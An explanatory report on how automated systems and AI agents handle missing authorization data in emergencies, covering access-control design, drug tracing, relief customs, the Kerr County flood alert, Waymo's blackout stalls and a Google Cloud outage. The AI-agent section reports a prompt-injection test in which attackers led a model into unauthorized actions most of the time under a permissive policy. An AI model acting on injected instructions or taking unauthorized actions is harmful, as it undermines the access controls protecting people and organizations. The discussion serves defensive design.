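# How autonomous systems should act when authorization data is missing in an emergency

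## What authorization metadata is and why its absence stops a system

Authorization metadata is the data an automated system checks to decide whether it may carry out an action. Hospitals, warehouses, banks and cloud services all depend on it. A medicine cabinet reads a badge before it opens, and a records system checks for a consent flag before it sends a patient's file to another hospital. The data includes credentials, such as passwords, keys, certificates and badges, which prove who or what is making a request. It also includes provenance records, which show where an item or a piece of data came from and who has handled it. Labels and approvals make up much of the rest.

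In an emergency, this data often goes missing just when people need the action it controls. Floods cut networks, relief goods arrive without papers, and doctors turn up at hospitals where they have no account. A system that refuses whenever data is missing can then cause the harm it was built to prevent, but anyone who can fake an emergency can exploit a system that acts anyway. This conflict is old in computer security, health care and disaster response, and it now extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose steps and carry them out with tools on someone's behalf.

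### Who is asking and what they may do

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what that person or program may do. A requester can pass the first check and fail the second. The *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a woman who guards the gate at one company during the week and manages a shift at another at the weekend. The second company knows who she is, but she has no authority to guard its gate.

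ABAC stands for attribute-based access control, in which the rules refer to properties of the requester, the resource and the circumstances instead of listing names. One rule in the guide lets nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. A request under that rule would go roughly like this:

1. The nurse logs in, and the hospital's identity service confirms who she is.
2. She asks to open a record. A component in front of the record, which NIST calls the policy enforcement point, holds the request and passes it on.
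3. The policy decision point finds the rule that applies. To evaluate it, this component needs facts: the nurse's job and department, the type of record, sometimes the time, the place or the current threat level. It fetches them from information points such as the staff directory.
4. The decision point returns a permit or a deny, and the enforcement point opens the record or keeps it shut.

The facts in step 3 are the authorization metadata. (NIST, in its catalogue *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, uses nearly the same language and calls security attributes "a form of metadata".)

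These components can run in different places. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, place the enforcement point beside the resource, often inside the same program, while the decision point may run in another city. A flood can therefore leave the medicine and the lock undamaged but cut off the only component that can approve a request. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020) discusses this problem in networks where a request is not trusted merely because it comes from inside. If the decision point becomes unreachable, the whole organization may stop working, and the cause can be as simple as a hosting provider accidentally taking the service offline.

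### Default deny

Standard practice is to refuse any request that no rule grants, a policy called default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it as "fail-safe defaults" among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), and credited the idea to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser.

They argue that the designers of a large system will not think carefully about every object in it, so some objects will end up without a considered rule, and it is safer for those to stay closed. They also argue that a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to block someone who should have got in, and that person complains and somebody repairs it. When a mechanism instead lists whom to keep out, a mistake tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

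Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that a mistaken refusal is "a safe situation, since it will be quickly detected" holds only if the blocked user can wait for the repair. A clerk who cannot open a payroll file on Tuesday can open it on Wednesday, but if a clinic cannot get insulin and the repair takes a week, detecting the refusal at once does not help its patients. The argument therefore supports default deny as a starting point, but gives much weaker support to a refusal with no way around it in an emergency. Saltzer and Schroeder did not claim more. They wrote that their principles "do not represent absolute rules" and serve best as warnings, so a designer who breaks one should review the design and make sure that any trouble is accounted for or unimportant.

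Another of their principles, complete mediation, makes outages harder to handle. It requires a check on every access to every object, and they advised skepticism about systems that remember the result of an earlier check, since the requester's authority may have changed since then. NIST's guide is less strict. Under it, a system can fetch attributes in advance or keep copies of them, which helps when a decision is urgent or a site has no connection. A stored copy keeps a clinic's access working through an outage, but it also keeps access working for someone who lost the right to it that morning.

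### Failing closed, failing open and overriding

Default deny means refusing an action when the rules give no permission for it. A check can also fail to finish because the directory does not respond or a field that the rule depends on is blank. A system that then refuses the action fails closed, and one that allows it fails open. In practice, a decision point built on default deny also fails closed, because it treats an unfinished check as a lack of permission.

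Security engineers mostly regard failing open as a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, traces it to designers who want a product to "fail functional" and so keep support costs down. The example there is a network switch whose address table overflows, after which the switch may broadcast traffic that it should have sent to one recipient. An attacker can cause the overflow with forged addresses. This is the main objection to failing open: the attacker has no need to defeat the check and only has to break it. A missing field can have the same effect. An advisory from June 2026 in GCVE's *CWE-636* listing reported that OpenClaw, a framework for running AI agents, could fail open on messages from the chat service Mattermost when the channel type was missing. (The publisher later withdrew the entry because it duplicated another advisory.)

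Engineers who work on physical safety often design systems to fail open instead. Electric door locks, for example, generally unlock when the power fails so that people aren't trapped inside. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* describes a shop's emergency exit that outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency. The same building can fail open for leaving and closed for entering, so designers can choose for each action separately rather than for the whole system.

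An emergency override lets someone act despite a refusal, under set conditions. In health care and computing, people call it "break-glass", after fire alarms behind a glass cover. Brucker and Petritsch argue that strict enforcement always risks hindering people in their work, especially in exceptional cases, because staff then rely on processes they seldom use and have barely tested. NIST's catalogue includes an audited override for situations such as a threat to human life. Each organization defines the conditions for using it and the roles that may do so.

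The scope of an override limits which action it allows, on what, how much and for how long. An obligation is a duty attached to the override, such as giving a reason, notifying someone or accepting a later review. Emergency evidence means facts that support the claim of an emergency and do not come only from the person asking, such as a river gauge reading or a power company's outage notice. A pre-authorized emergency action is a narrow action that an organization approves ahead of time, so it needs no fresh approval when the emergency comes.

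All of these arrangements try to limit two errors. A wrongful refusal blocks a legitimate, urgent action. In a wrongful override, someone claims an emergency or the system assumes one, and the system allows an action it should have blocked. Given the same information, a looser rule leads to fewer wrongful refusals but more wrongful overrides. Two-person approval has the opposite effect. In its catalogue, NIST recommends it against insiders who abuse their access, but asks organizations to consider its risk where public safety needs an immediate response. A clinic that is wrongly refused insulin will complain, but a thief who gets it through a wrongful override will not, so an organization that judges its rules by complaints will hear mostly about refusals.

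### How the data goes missing

"Missing" covers at least seven situations.

- Nobody ever created the data. A volunteer doctor from another region has no account, or a donated pallet never had a label.
- It expired. Passwords and certificates carry end dates to limit the value of a stolen copy, and those dates arrive during a disaster as on any other day.
- Someone lost it, or water ruined the paper and the only disk.
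- It is unreachable: it exists, intact, on a server that the decision point cannot contact.
- It is malformed. Something arrives, but the software cannot read it, as with half a barcode or a truncated signature.
- It is mismatched. NIST's guide describes a person whose own organization uses the title "Job Lead" and who wants information from an organization that uses "Task Lead" for the same role. Until someone maps one title to the other, the rule does not recognize the role.
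- Someone removed it on purpose. That may be a thief cutting off a label, or an administrator revoking the rights of a dismissed employee.

All seven cases often produce the same result at the decision point, which receives a blank field, an error, or no reply within the time limit. But the right response varies widely between them. Renewing an expired certificate is close to a formality if the holder still has the job, whereas a revoked right is a deliberate refusal that an override would undo.

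Better records can separate some of these cases. NIST's guide describes data about the attributes themselves, such as how fresh a value is and how far to trust the authority behind it. A directory that marks an account as revoked, instead of deleting it, lets the decision point tell a dismissed employee from a stranger. But a flooded site would need these records most while the directory is unreachable, when it can't use them.

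### When an AI agent asks or decides

NIST's guide already allowed for software as a requester, provided that it acts for a person or organization with the authority to perform the requested action. AI agents make that arrangement harder to maintain. The NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) expects the scale and range of automated actions to grow very fast. Its open questions include how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit it to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received over 600 formal responses.

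Misjudging a request can do more harm when an agent does it than when a clerk does. An agent can handle requests far faster, and copies of one model with the same instructions will tend to misjudge the same request in the same way, whereas a second clerk might judge it differently. An attacker who finds a story that works at one site can try it at every other site before anyone has read the logs from the first.

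Agents also act on what they read, so anyone who can put text in front of them can try to steer them. Planting such instructions in a message, document or web page is called prompt injection. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a live test with a $5,000 bounty in which attackers persuaded the model to take unauthorized actions 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy. In Uchibeke's design, program code checks each action against a signed credential and a written policy before the action runs, so a deceived model can request an action but can't run it unless it passes the check. Under a restrictive policy, comparable attackers failed in all 879 attempts.

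Uchibeke works for a company that develops this kind of control, which limits the result. More importantly, a policy of refusing everything would also have scored zero. The code denies an action when the credential is invalid, expired or suspended, or when the policy is unavailable, so a network failure gets the same response as an attack. The design has a third outcome, which passes the decision to a person, but the algorithm reaches it only after every other check has succeeded, and the reference version does not implement it yet.

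If a model serves as the decision point, there is no such barrier, and a persuasive message acts on the decision directly.

Break-glass access in a hospital also relies on the threat of discipline, since a nurse who opens a neighbor's record without cause may lose her job. An agent has no job to lose. Reviewers can read its logs, correct its instructions or withdraw its access, but it would be unwise to count on the prospect of a review to restrain it beforehand. Saltzer and Schroeder defined a principal, the entity that receives permissions, as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". An agent can hold permissions without being able to be held accountable for how it uses them, which is why Booth and colleagues want to tie each agent to specific users.

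### A fictional example: insulin in a flood

Suppose a river has flooded a district, and an AI agent runs the relief warehouse there. The agent reads requests, checks them and releases stock through the dispatch system. It receives a message in a clinic's name, reporting that the clinic has run out of insulin and requesting delivery the same day. The identity server, which would confirm that the message comes from the clinic, is down. The warehouse has insulin, but the lot has no provenance record, so the agent cannot tell who made it, who has handled it or whether it stayed cold in transit.

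The dispatch system fails closed, so it stops the request on both counts. If the clinic is genuine and the lot is sound, this is a wrongful refusal, and some of the clinic's patients could die within days without insulin. If the sender is an impostor, releasing the insulin would be a wrongful override, and the stock would be gone when the real clinic asked for it. The flood is real in either case, so the flood warning is evidence that clinics may be short of medicine, but it doesn't identify the sender of this message.

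How much to release, if anything, depends on how likely each error is and how much harm it would do, and the agent has options between full release and refusal. The agent should treat the two gaps separately. The identity data is only unreachable, and a call to a number the clinic registered before the flood might replace it. The missing provenance record is a harder problem because the agent cannot tell why it is missing. A donor in a hurry may never have made one, rain may have destroyed it, or a thief may have removed it to hide where the lot came from. The phone call could confirm the clinic's identity without showing whether the insulin is safe to inject.

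## Goods held up because labels, papers or origin records are missing

Warehouses, ports and pharmacies check goods before releasing them. Staff or software read the label on an item, compare it with the item's record, and release the item or hold it. The insulin lot in the flood example would fail this check. The cause of a hold may be software, a rule or a person who left something out, and the remedy depends on the cause. Faster software, for example, would not release an item held because someone left a form blank.

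### The check, step by step

US medicine wholesalers check deliveries with a largely automated system. The manufacturer sends an electronic file listing the packages in a shipment, and each package carries a barcode with its product code, serial number, lot number and expiry date. When the truck arrives, a worker scans the barcodes and the wholesaler's software looks for each package in the file. If the entries match, the medicine goes into stock.

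Scanning every package in a large delivery of medicines is slow, so staff often scan a case and rely on the file for what is inside. In *Enhanced Drug Distribution Security at the Package Level* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against this if the manufacturer's seal is broken. It considers the contents suspect unless a government inspector opened the case and documented it.

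A gap at any step leads to a hold. The Healthcare Distribution Alliance, the distributors' trade body, lists the possible gaps under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA) in its *Exceptions Handling Guidelines for the DSCSA* (2022). If damage makes a barcode unreadable, the wholesaler returns the package to the manufacturer, even when the medicine inside is fine. At the lookup step, the file may never have arrived, or it may use a product code missing from the wholesaler's reference list. At the comparison step, the file may list ten bottles when twelve arrived, which leaves two without a record.

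The software can flag the error, but people do most of the repair. Staff put the product in quarantine, where nobody may sell it, and email the manufacturer. HDA's sample message for a shipment with no data lists the drug name, lot and serial number as "N/A", so the manufacturer has to find the shipment from its order and tracking numbers. The manufacturer then checks that it did not send the same data to another distributor. It must transmit only the missing entries, because the wholesaler's software rejects a file that repeats the whole shipment. If the repair takes several days, the wholesaler will probably send the medicine back.

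### Unidentified containers in the Gulf War

Far more goods were held up during the Gulf War of 1990–91, though software was not the cause. *Defense Inventory* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), says that nobody could readily identify the contents of more than half of 40,000 large shipping containers. The Army estimated that better tracking could have saved $2 billion.

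To move quickly in the first Gulf War, commanders "pushed" supplies into the region and sent combat units ahead of support units. GAO found in 1991 that the Army and Marine Corps lost track of what had arrived. The documents for many containers described the contents only as general cargo, according to Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system* (2003). Thousands of containers sat at the ports, buried under new arrivals. Units that had not received their supplies ordered them again, which brought more containers to the same ports. A check that looked only for blank fields would have missed the vague descriptions, because "general cargo" counts as an entry.

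GAO's "more than half" counts containers that people could not identify, not those they had to open. The evidence on opening comes from the journey home. Under orders to leave quickly, many units packed without taking an inventory or preparing documents, and GAO reported in 1992 that military teams at US ports had to open the majority of these containers. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* describes how depots then had to examine the contents of each container before anyone could use them. The Army also faced large fees for returning leased containers late.

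The Defense Department responded with a program called Total Asset Visibility. The military also began using radio tags, which identify a container and its listed contents without anyone opening it. But a tag can transmit only what someone has entered. At a center in Kuwait during the later war in Iraq, auditors found hundreds of pallets, containers and boxes that units had again shipped without the required descriptions. Their report, *Defense Logistics*, says some of the goods appeared to be deteriorating in the desert.

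### Relief goods at customs

Customs holds can also come from unprepared offices. *A new module in ASYCUDA speeds up the processing of relief consignments* (2017) reports that customs offices sometimes release relief goods months after arrival, and that some goods may never reach the people who need them. It attributes the delays to authorities that are not ready for so many consignments at once. It is unclear how often holds last that long. UNECE's *Recommendation No. 44* (2021) calls the first fifteen days after a natural disaster critical for relief, and by that measure a month-long hold has nearly the same effect as a refusal.

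Software has also sped up release. The day after an explosion wrecked much of Beirut's port in August 2020, customs processed over 350 containers through ASYCUDA World, a system that the UN trade and development agency (UNCTAD) supplies to more than 100 countries. Lebanon ran it in the cloud, which probably helped, since the explosion might have knocked out a system hosted at the port. The container count comes from UNCTAD itself and covers containers in general, so we can't tell from it how fast relief goods moved.

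Customs law has a simpler remedy for relief goods with incomplete papers. Under the relief chapter of the revised Kyoto Convention, an international agreement on customs procedures, customs accepts a provisional or incomplete declaration, which the importer must complete within a set period. Officers can also check papers before the goods arrive, and they open consignments only in exceptional circumstances. Global Hand's *Kyoto Convention* describes guidelines for applying the convention's annex on relief consignments, along with a model agreement for emergencies.

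ASYREC, the Automated System for Relief Emergency Consignments, is meant to automate the prioritization and fast processing of relief goods, according to WCO News' *Flash Info*. UNCTAD and the UN's humanitarian office designed it as an addition to the customs system. It records whether a consignment has arrived, is under control or has left customs, and governments can use it to manage duty waivers. UNCTAD says it can also run in the cloud if a country's own customs system is down.

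Adoption has been slow. According to UNCTAD (2022), the two UN bodies signed their agreement in 2014 and showed a first version of the software in 2016. Vanuatu then became the first country to pilot it, according to UNCTAD's *ASYCUDA’s Relief Consignment Software Will Help Accelerate Release of Emergency Consignments*. At a later workshop in Fiji, officials from 14 Pacific nations were still exploring its potential. The software's features could plausibly shorten delays, but describing them doesn't show that they do.

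### Medicines that arrive without electronic data

The US Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 forbids a wholesaler to accept ownership of a medicine unless the previous owner provides its tracing data (United States Code, *Pharmaceutical Distribution Supply Chain*, 2014). Software detects the missing data, but a wholesaler with paper files would also have had to refuse the medicine. When the requirement for electronic data took effect for wholesalers in August 2025, an executive at Cencora, one of the three largest, wrote in a post quoted by Pharmaceutical Commerce (2025) that even lifesaving drugs on the receiving dock would not move without data, and that the company would turn trucks away.

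FDA accepts that a discrepancy may be a clerical error, and asks the buyer to resolve it within 10 business days and not to resell the product until then. An earlier draft allowed three days, which HDA called unrealistic. Manufacturers at a September 2025 meeting said that fewer than 1% of these problems take more than 24 hours to correct, but some pharmacies there reported delays affecting up to tens of thousands of prescriptions, according to Partnership for DSCSA Governance's *FDA-PDG Town Hall* (2025). These reports can both be true, because a small share of a very large trade is still many packages. Participants also feared that patients would be turned away at the counter, but this was a forecast, made two months before the deadline for larger pharmacies.

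FDA had delayed enforcement to avoid such holds. In July 2024 the chain pharmacies' association told the agency that only 25% to 50% of manufacturers were sending distributors accurate and complete data, RAPS (2024) reported. Strict enforcement could have stopped a large part of the drug supply. That October the agency granted temporary exemptions to companies that had already begun setting up their data connections. FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions from Section 582(g)(1)* (2024) explained that companies were struggling to fix missing data without delaying products, some of which were already in shortage.

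The exemptions ended in 2025, on May 27 for manufacturers, August 27 for wholesalers and November 27 for larger pharmacies. Small pharmacies, whose owners employ at most 25 full-time pharmacists and technicians, were exempt until November 2026, but FDA has extended this to November 27, 2027, while it studies whether they can comply, according to its *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*. Other companies can apply for individual waivers. Small pharmacies must still buy from authorized sellers and investigate suspect products, according to *Pharmacies speak up on DSCSA* (2026) from NCPA, the independent pharmacists' association.

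The tracing duty applies to a "transaction", which the Act defines to exclude distribution for emergency medical reasons, including a declared public health emergency. A drug shortage not caused by a public health emergency does not qualify. FDA applied this exclusion to COVID-19 in 2020. According to the law firm Covington (2020), the guidance allowed companies distributing medicines for the emergency to skip certain tracing and labeling requirements, but they should deal with trusted sources and generally still had to keep suspect products from patients.

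When the emergency declaration expired on May 11, 2023, the agency replaced that guidance with a narrower exemption. It covered only prescription drugs for COVID-19 that entered commerce before November 27, 2024, and lasted until each product's expiry date. Under FDA's *DSCSA Exemptions From Certain Requirements Under Section 582 of the FD&C Act* (2023), pharmacies investigating a suspect product still had to verify its lot number, and companies were to keep following the ordinary rules if they could do so without delaying supplies. This is a good model for an emergency rule because it removes the data requirement but keeps the duty to act on signs of a fake.

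Even when a legal exemption applies, the software at the loading dock will keep flagging the missing file unless someone adjusts the settings or recognizes the exemption. FDA recommended that companies relying on the exemption tell their trading partners, which would help prevent such holds.

### What goes wrong without the checks

The Gulf War also provides evidence for keeping records. Some units took supplies meant for others without signing for them, and GAO (1993) found that the Army's loss of control over equipment left the equipment open to theft. Lapses were also reported with the military's most sensitive handheld missiles. GAO's *Inventory Management* (1994) describes how auditors visited all 78 land-based storage sites and counted every missile container to find out whether any missiles were missing. They judged the missiles vulnerable to theft and undetected losses.

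If two medicine packages carry the same serial number, at least one has a false label, and the FDA tells companies to treat such products as suspect. Serial numbers also let a manufacturer identify stolen packages, so a later buyer has a chance of recognizing them. A wholesaler that waived the serial number check for every delivery described as urgent would lose both protections, and sellers of stolen medicine could avoid the check by calling their deliveries urgent.

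This is a sound reason to have the records, but it doesn't show how many counterfeit or diverted goods the checks have stopped. Without that number, nobody can say whether a given check prevents more harm than its holds cause. Manufacturers described quick repairs, which suggests that most gaps in ordinary trade are mistakes. A disaster could raise or lower that proportion, because it creates more honest gaps but also gives thieves a better excuse for missing records.

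### Release, inspection or a later record

Releasing the goods at once is the fastest remedy. It suits items such as blankets, which can do little harm even if the missing record would have revealed a problem. However, nobody knows later what went where, so units order the same things again.

Quarantine with fast inspection works when looking at the goods can supply the missing information. Opening a container marked "general cargo" shows what is in it, provided there are enough people to open the containers. Some facts can be checked remotely. The Act gives a manufacturer 24 hours to tell an authorized buyer whether a package's identifier matches one that it issued. HDA's guidelines also allow a manufacturer to keep a product on the market despite an unresolvable discrepancy, for instance during a shortage. The manufacturer, which knows the product, accepts responsibility for that decision,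 and the wholesaler documents the instruction and relies on it.

Releasing goods first and completing the paperwork later, as in the customs rule for relief goods, works well when the missing facts affect money or bookkeeping, such as the duty owed or an address. If the completed form shows that the importer owed duty, customs can still collect it. The method works much less well for facts about safety, because a patient may have used the medicine before the record arrives. A late record can still show which patients to warn.

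Completing the paperwork later also requires a minimum record made at release, showing what left, how much, who took it and which fields are still blank. Someone must be responsible for filling in those fields by a set date. The units leaving the Gulf had no such record, so the port teams had to open boxes to reconstruct one.

For the insulin in the flooded warehouse, the agent could keep the lot in quarantine and send its serial numbers to the manufacturer. A match would make a counterfeit less likely, though someone could have copied the numbers. The match would not show whether the insulin had stayed cold. HDA says some manufacturers destroy misdelivered medicine because they cannot rule out a temperature problem in transit. The agent would need a temperature log from the donor, or a different lot.

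## Approvals and checks that fail during floods, blackouts and outages

A flood warning may be useful for less than an hour, so a delay in approving or sending it can do the same harm as a refusal. In a widely reported case in Kerr County, Texas, in 2025, a dispatcher told a firefighter that a phone alert needed a supervisor's approval. Later testimony suggests that the approval took about a minute and that most of the delay came afterwards.

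### The flood alert in Kerr County

The Guadalupe River flooded before dawn on July 4, 2025, and killed 119 people in the county. The county could warn residents through CodeRED, a web-based service that sends texts and recorded messages to people who have signed up. At 4:22 a.m. a volunteer firefighter radioed the sheriff's dispatchers and asked for a CodeRED alert telling people in Hunt, a community on the river, to find higher ground. CBS News' *Some Texas flood alerts were delayed as officials waited for authorization* quotes the answer from a recording: "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor."

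Reporters had the recording within days, and some early coverage blamed the wait for approval. Good Morning America (2025) put the delay at nearly six hours. Sheriff Larry Leitha gave state lawmakers a different account on July 31. According to Ligon's *Kerr County officials give timeline of emergency response to flooding*, Leitha said a sergeant approved the alert at 4:23 and the sheriff's office issued it at 5:01.

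Leitha attributed the gap to the dispatchers being overwhelmed, according to Texas Public Radio's *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4* (2025). In those 39 minutes, the two dispatchers on duty took 19 calls for help and handled 168 radio transmissions, or more than four a minute. At some point that night, one of them spent 24 minutes on the phone with two children whose cabin was filling with water, according to The Kerr County Lead's *Kerr County officials detail response to deadly July 4 flood*. The other dispatcher had to handle everything else during that call.

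Published accounts give at least four times for the alert:

- 4:40 a.m. Records that The Texas Tribune obtained later include a message telling people near the river or Highway 39 in the Hunt area to evacuate or get to high ground. It reached 1,113 users.
- 5:01 a.m. This is the sheriff's figure.
- 5:34 a.m. KSAT's *Flood timeline* (2025) gives this as the earliest alert in any records the San Antonio station had seen.
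- 10:04 a.m. An unnamed source told KSAT that some residents received no alert before then, which explains the early figure of nearly six hours.

The later times don't rule out the earlier ones, because the county may have sent several alerts to different areas. The mayor of Kerrville remembered getting his at 6 a.m. The 4:40 and 5:01 times are harder to reconcile. The 4:40 record is stronger evidence of when the first message went out, because it includes the wording and the number of recipients. The 5:01 time may also refer to a second message. If the sergeant approved at 4:23, approval took one minute of a delay that lasted either 18 or 39 minutes.

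The one-minute approval is uncertain because it rests on the timeline from Sheriff Leitha, who was answering for his own office. It is also unclear who was supposed to approve alerts. John David Trolinger, a former county IT director who helped install CodeRED, told CBS News that approval was the sheriff's responsibility when he worked there. Leitha testified that he was woken at about 4:20. The approval rule may therefore have caused more delay than the timeline suggests, but the public evidence does not support blaming it for most of the delay.

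It is also unclear how many people a faster alert would have saved. According to Lauer, Johnson and colleagues in *'We don't have an incident command right now'*, the first call from Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp where 27 campers and counselors died, came at 3:57, and a river gauge near Hunt read almost 24 feet by 4:16. Cell service was patchy, and CodeRED reached only subscribers. Farther downstream, at riverside RV parks near Kerrville, a rescuer reported children trapped in the water at 4:35. More than 40 people died in that area. An alert at 4:23 might have given people there about ten minutes' warning, but the message that went out was addressed to Hunt.

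A much longer delay came before anyone asked for the alert. The National Weather Service issued its first flash flood warning at 1:14 a.m., and that warning went out on CodeRED. But The Texas Tribune (2025) reported from the hearing that the sheriff, the county judge and the emergency management coordinator were all asleep in the early hours. In Kendall County, by contrast, the coordinator was up at midnight with an "uneasy feeling" and opened the emergency operations center at 4 a.m. (Camp Mystic's own planning was a separate problem, which an investigative report for Texas lawmakers criticized in June 2026, according to Gainey (2026), in *Report heading to Texas leaders cites Camp Mystic emergency planning failures*.)

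Some lawmakers at the hearing were interested in alerts that go out automatically as the river rises. Such alerts would be a pre-authorized emergency action, with the river gauge providing the evidence of an emergency, and they would have worked even if every official had been asleep. *'We were ready to go'* (Hudspeth and Taylor, 2026) reports that when the county flooded again in July 2026, its leaders credited early warnings and crews staged in advance.

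### Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis there to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. During the blackout, the workers fell behind on these requests.

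Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says the first signals failed around noon but caused no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume, and answers slowed. Some cars stood at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

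Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point, and the company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. This count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams as well as at dark signals. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) has reported "over 1500" stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted each stop as a separate car. Its count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve is consistent with Waymo's percentage.

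The harm to emergency crews is better documented than the number of stalled cars. According to SFCTA's account of a city hearing in March 2026, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars obstructed fire crews at two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. In January, Waymo had told the state commission only of a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The surge also slowed answers on Waymo's hotline for responders, so crews had trouble reporting cars they wanted moved. In one case city officials waited almost an hour for a response.

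Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Autonomous cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, but stopping in an intersection does not by itself put a car in a safe state. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Smith argues that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum for the state a car falls back to when it cannot continue. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff might have had to free particular cars first.

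Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. It has added an internal alarm for sudden rises in requests about dead signals, and staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. At the hearing, the company would not say how many remote workers it has per car, so outsiders can't calculate how large a surge it could handle.

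The California Public Utilities Commission and the state Department of Motor Vehicles said they were looking into the stalls, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Neither appears to have published a finding on the blackout, and their later decisions concern other matters. In August 2026, the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle. In November, the motor vehicle department ordered Waymo off California freeways after problems in construction zones, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). San Francisco's mayor has asked for statewide standards for autonomous vehicles in emergencies and at major events, after gridlock involving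 Waymo cars on July 4, 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

### Why a backlog grows so fast

If requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, the waiting time grows for as long as the surge lasts. If *a* requests arrive per minute and staff answer *c* per minute, the backlog after *t* minutes is (*a* − *c*) × *t*. A new request has to wait for staff to clear that backlog, which takes (*a* − *c*) × *t* ÷ *c* minutes.

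Here is an example with invented numbers. Twenty remote workers each need a minute per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. On a normal day 12 requests arrive each minute and hardly anyone waits. A blackout raises this to 30 a minute:

- After half an hour the backlog is 300 requests, and a new one waits 15 minutes.
- After an hour it is 600, and a new one waits half an hour.
- If arrivals then drop back to 12 a minute, the staff gain on the backlog by only 8 a minute and need another 75 minutes to clear it.

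In a real fleet, the number of cars limits the wait. If each waiting car has one open request, a fleet of 800 cars can have at most 800 requests in the queue. With these numbers, the wait would stop growing at 40 minutes, when every car would be stopped.

Waits also grow long even when demand is below capacity, because requests arrive in bunches. Suppose one supervisor can decide 10 requests an hour on average. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and handling times vary at random, the average time from request to decision is 1 ÷ (10 − *a*) hours, where *a* is now the number of requests per hour. That is 12 minutes at 5 requests an hour, one hour at 9, and ten hours at 9.9. An organization that looks only at its average workload will therefore think its approval channel has room to spare when it has almost none, which is why load tests of the channel matter.

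An organization can rarely double its staff within minutes, but it can answer the most urgent requests first. If 10 of the 300 waiting cars in the example are blocking ambulances, the staff could answer all 10 in about a minute, provided that the system can identify those cars. Smith suspects that the industry manages such queues badly. Waymo told the city that it has since created a kind of triage for operational problems.

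The most effective remedy is probably to send fewer requests. In the blackout, hundreds of cars needed help with much the same question, and the answer depended partly on the fact that the power was out across the region. If marking the region as blacked out halved the requests in the example, 15 would arrive each minute. The staff could answer 20, so no lasting backlog would form. However, an error in that marking would affect every car in the region, whereas a remote worker's mistake affects one car at one intersection.

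### The Google Cloud crash

Automated checks don't have to wait for a person, but they can all fail at once. On June 12, 2025, blank fields in policy data caused Google's cloud services to fail around the world, according to Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full.

Google Cloud checks that each request it receives is authorized and within the customer's quota, the limit on how much that customer may use. A program called Service Control does part of this checking. On May 29, Google added code to it for extra quota checks. The new code lacked proper error handling. It would run only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, so the region-by-region rollout never tested it.

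At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, ran the new code and crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same data and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. They had built an off switch for the new code and finished rolling it out within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Most regions then recovered. In one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database, and full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google took about an hour to post the first notice to customers because its public status page depended on the same infrastructure. Ventrata's own web orders and payments were affected in the meantime.

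The requests failed because Service Control had stopped running, not because it had examined them and found them unauthorized. Some customers did see what looked like refusals, though. *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a company that measures internet services from outside, recorded mostly timeouts and server errors, but also codes that mean "unauthorized" or "forbidden". Spotify returned "unauthorized" throughout. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control survived and treated the blank fields as a denial. Google's report mentions only the crash, so this remains an outsider's interpretation. The difference matters to someone repairing the fault, because a "forbidden" message would lead them to look for a revoked permission when none had been revoked.

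Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. It also promised to improve its error handling and "if need be fail open". It did not specify which checks would fail open. Failing open is easy to defend for a quota check, since some customers would probably exceed their limits for an hour. For a permission check, it could expose one customer's data to another, and an attacker who could crash the check would get in. The promise is not evidence that Google plans to skip permission checks during an outage.

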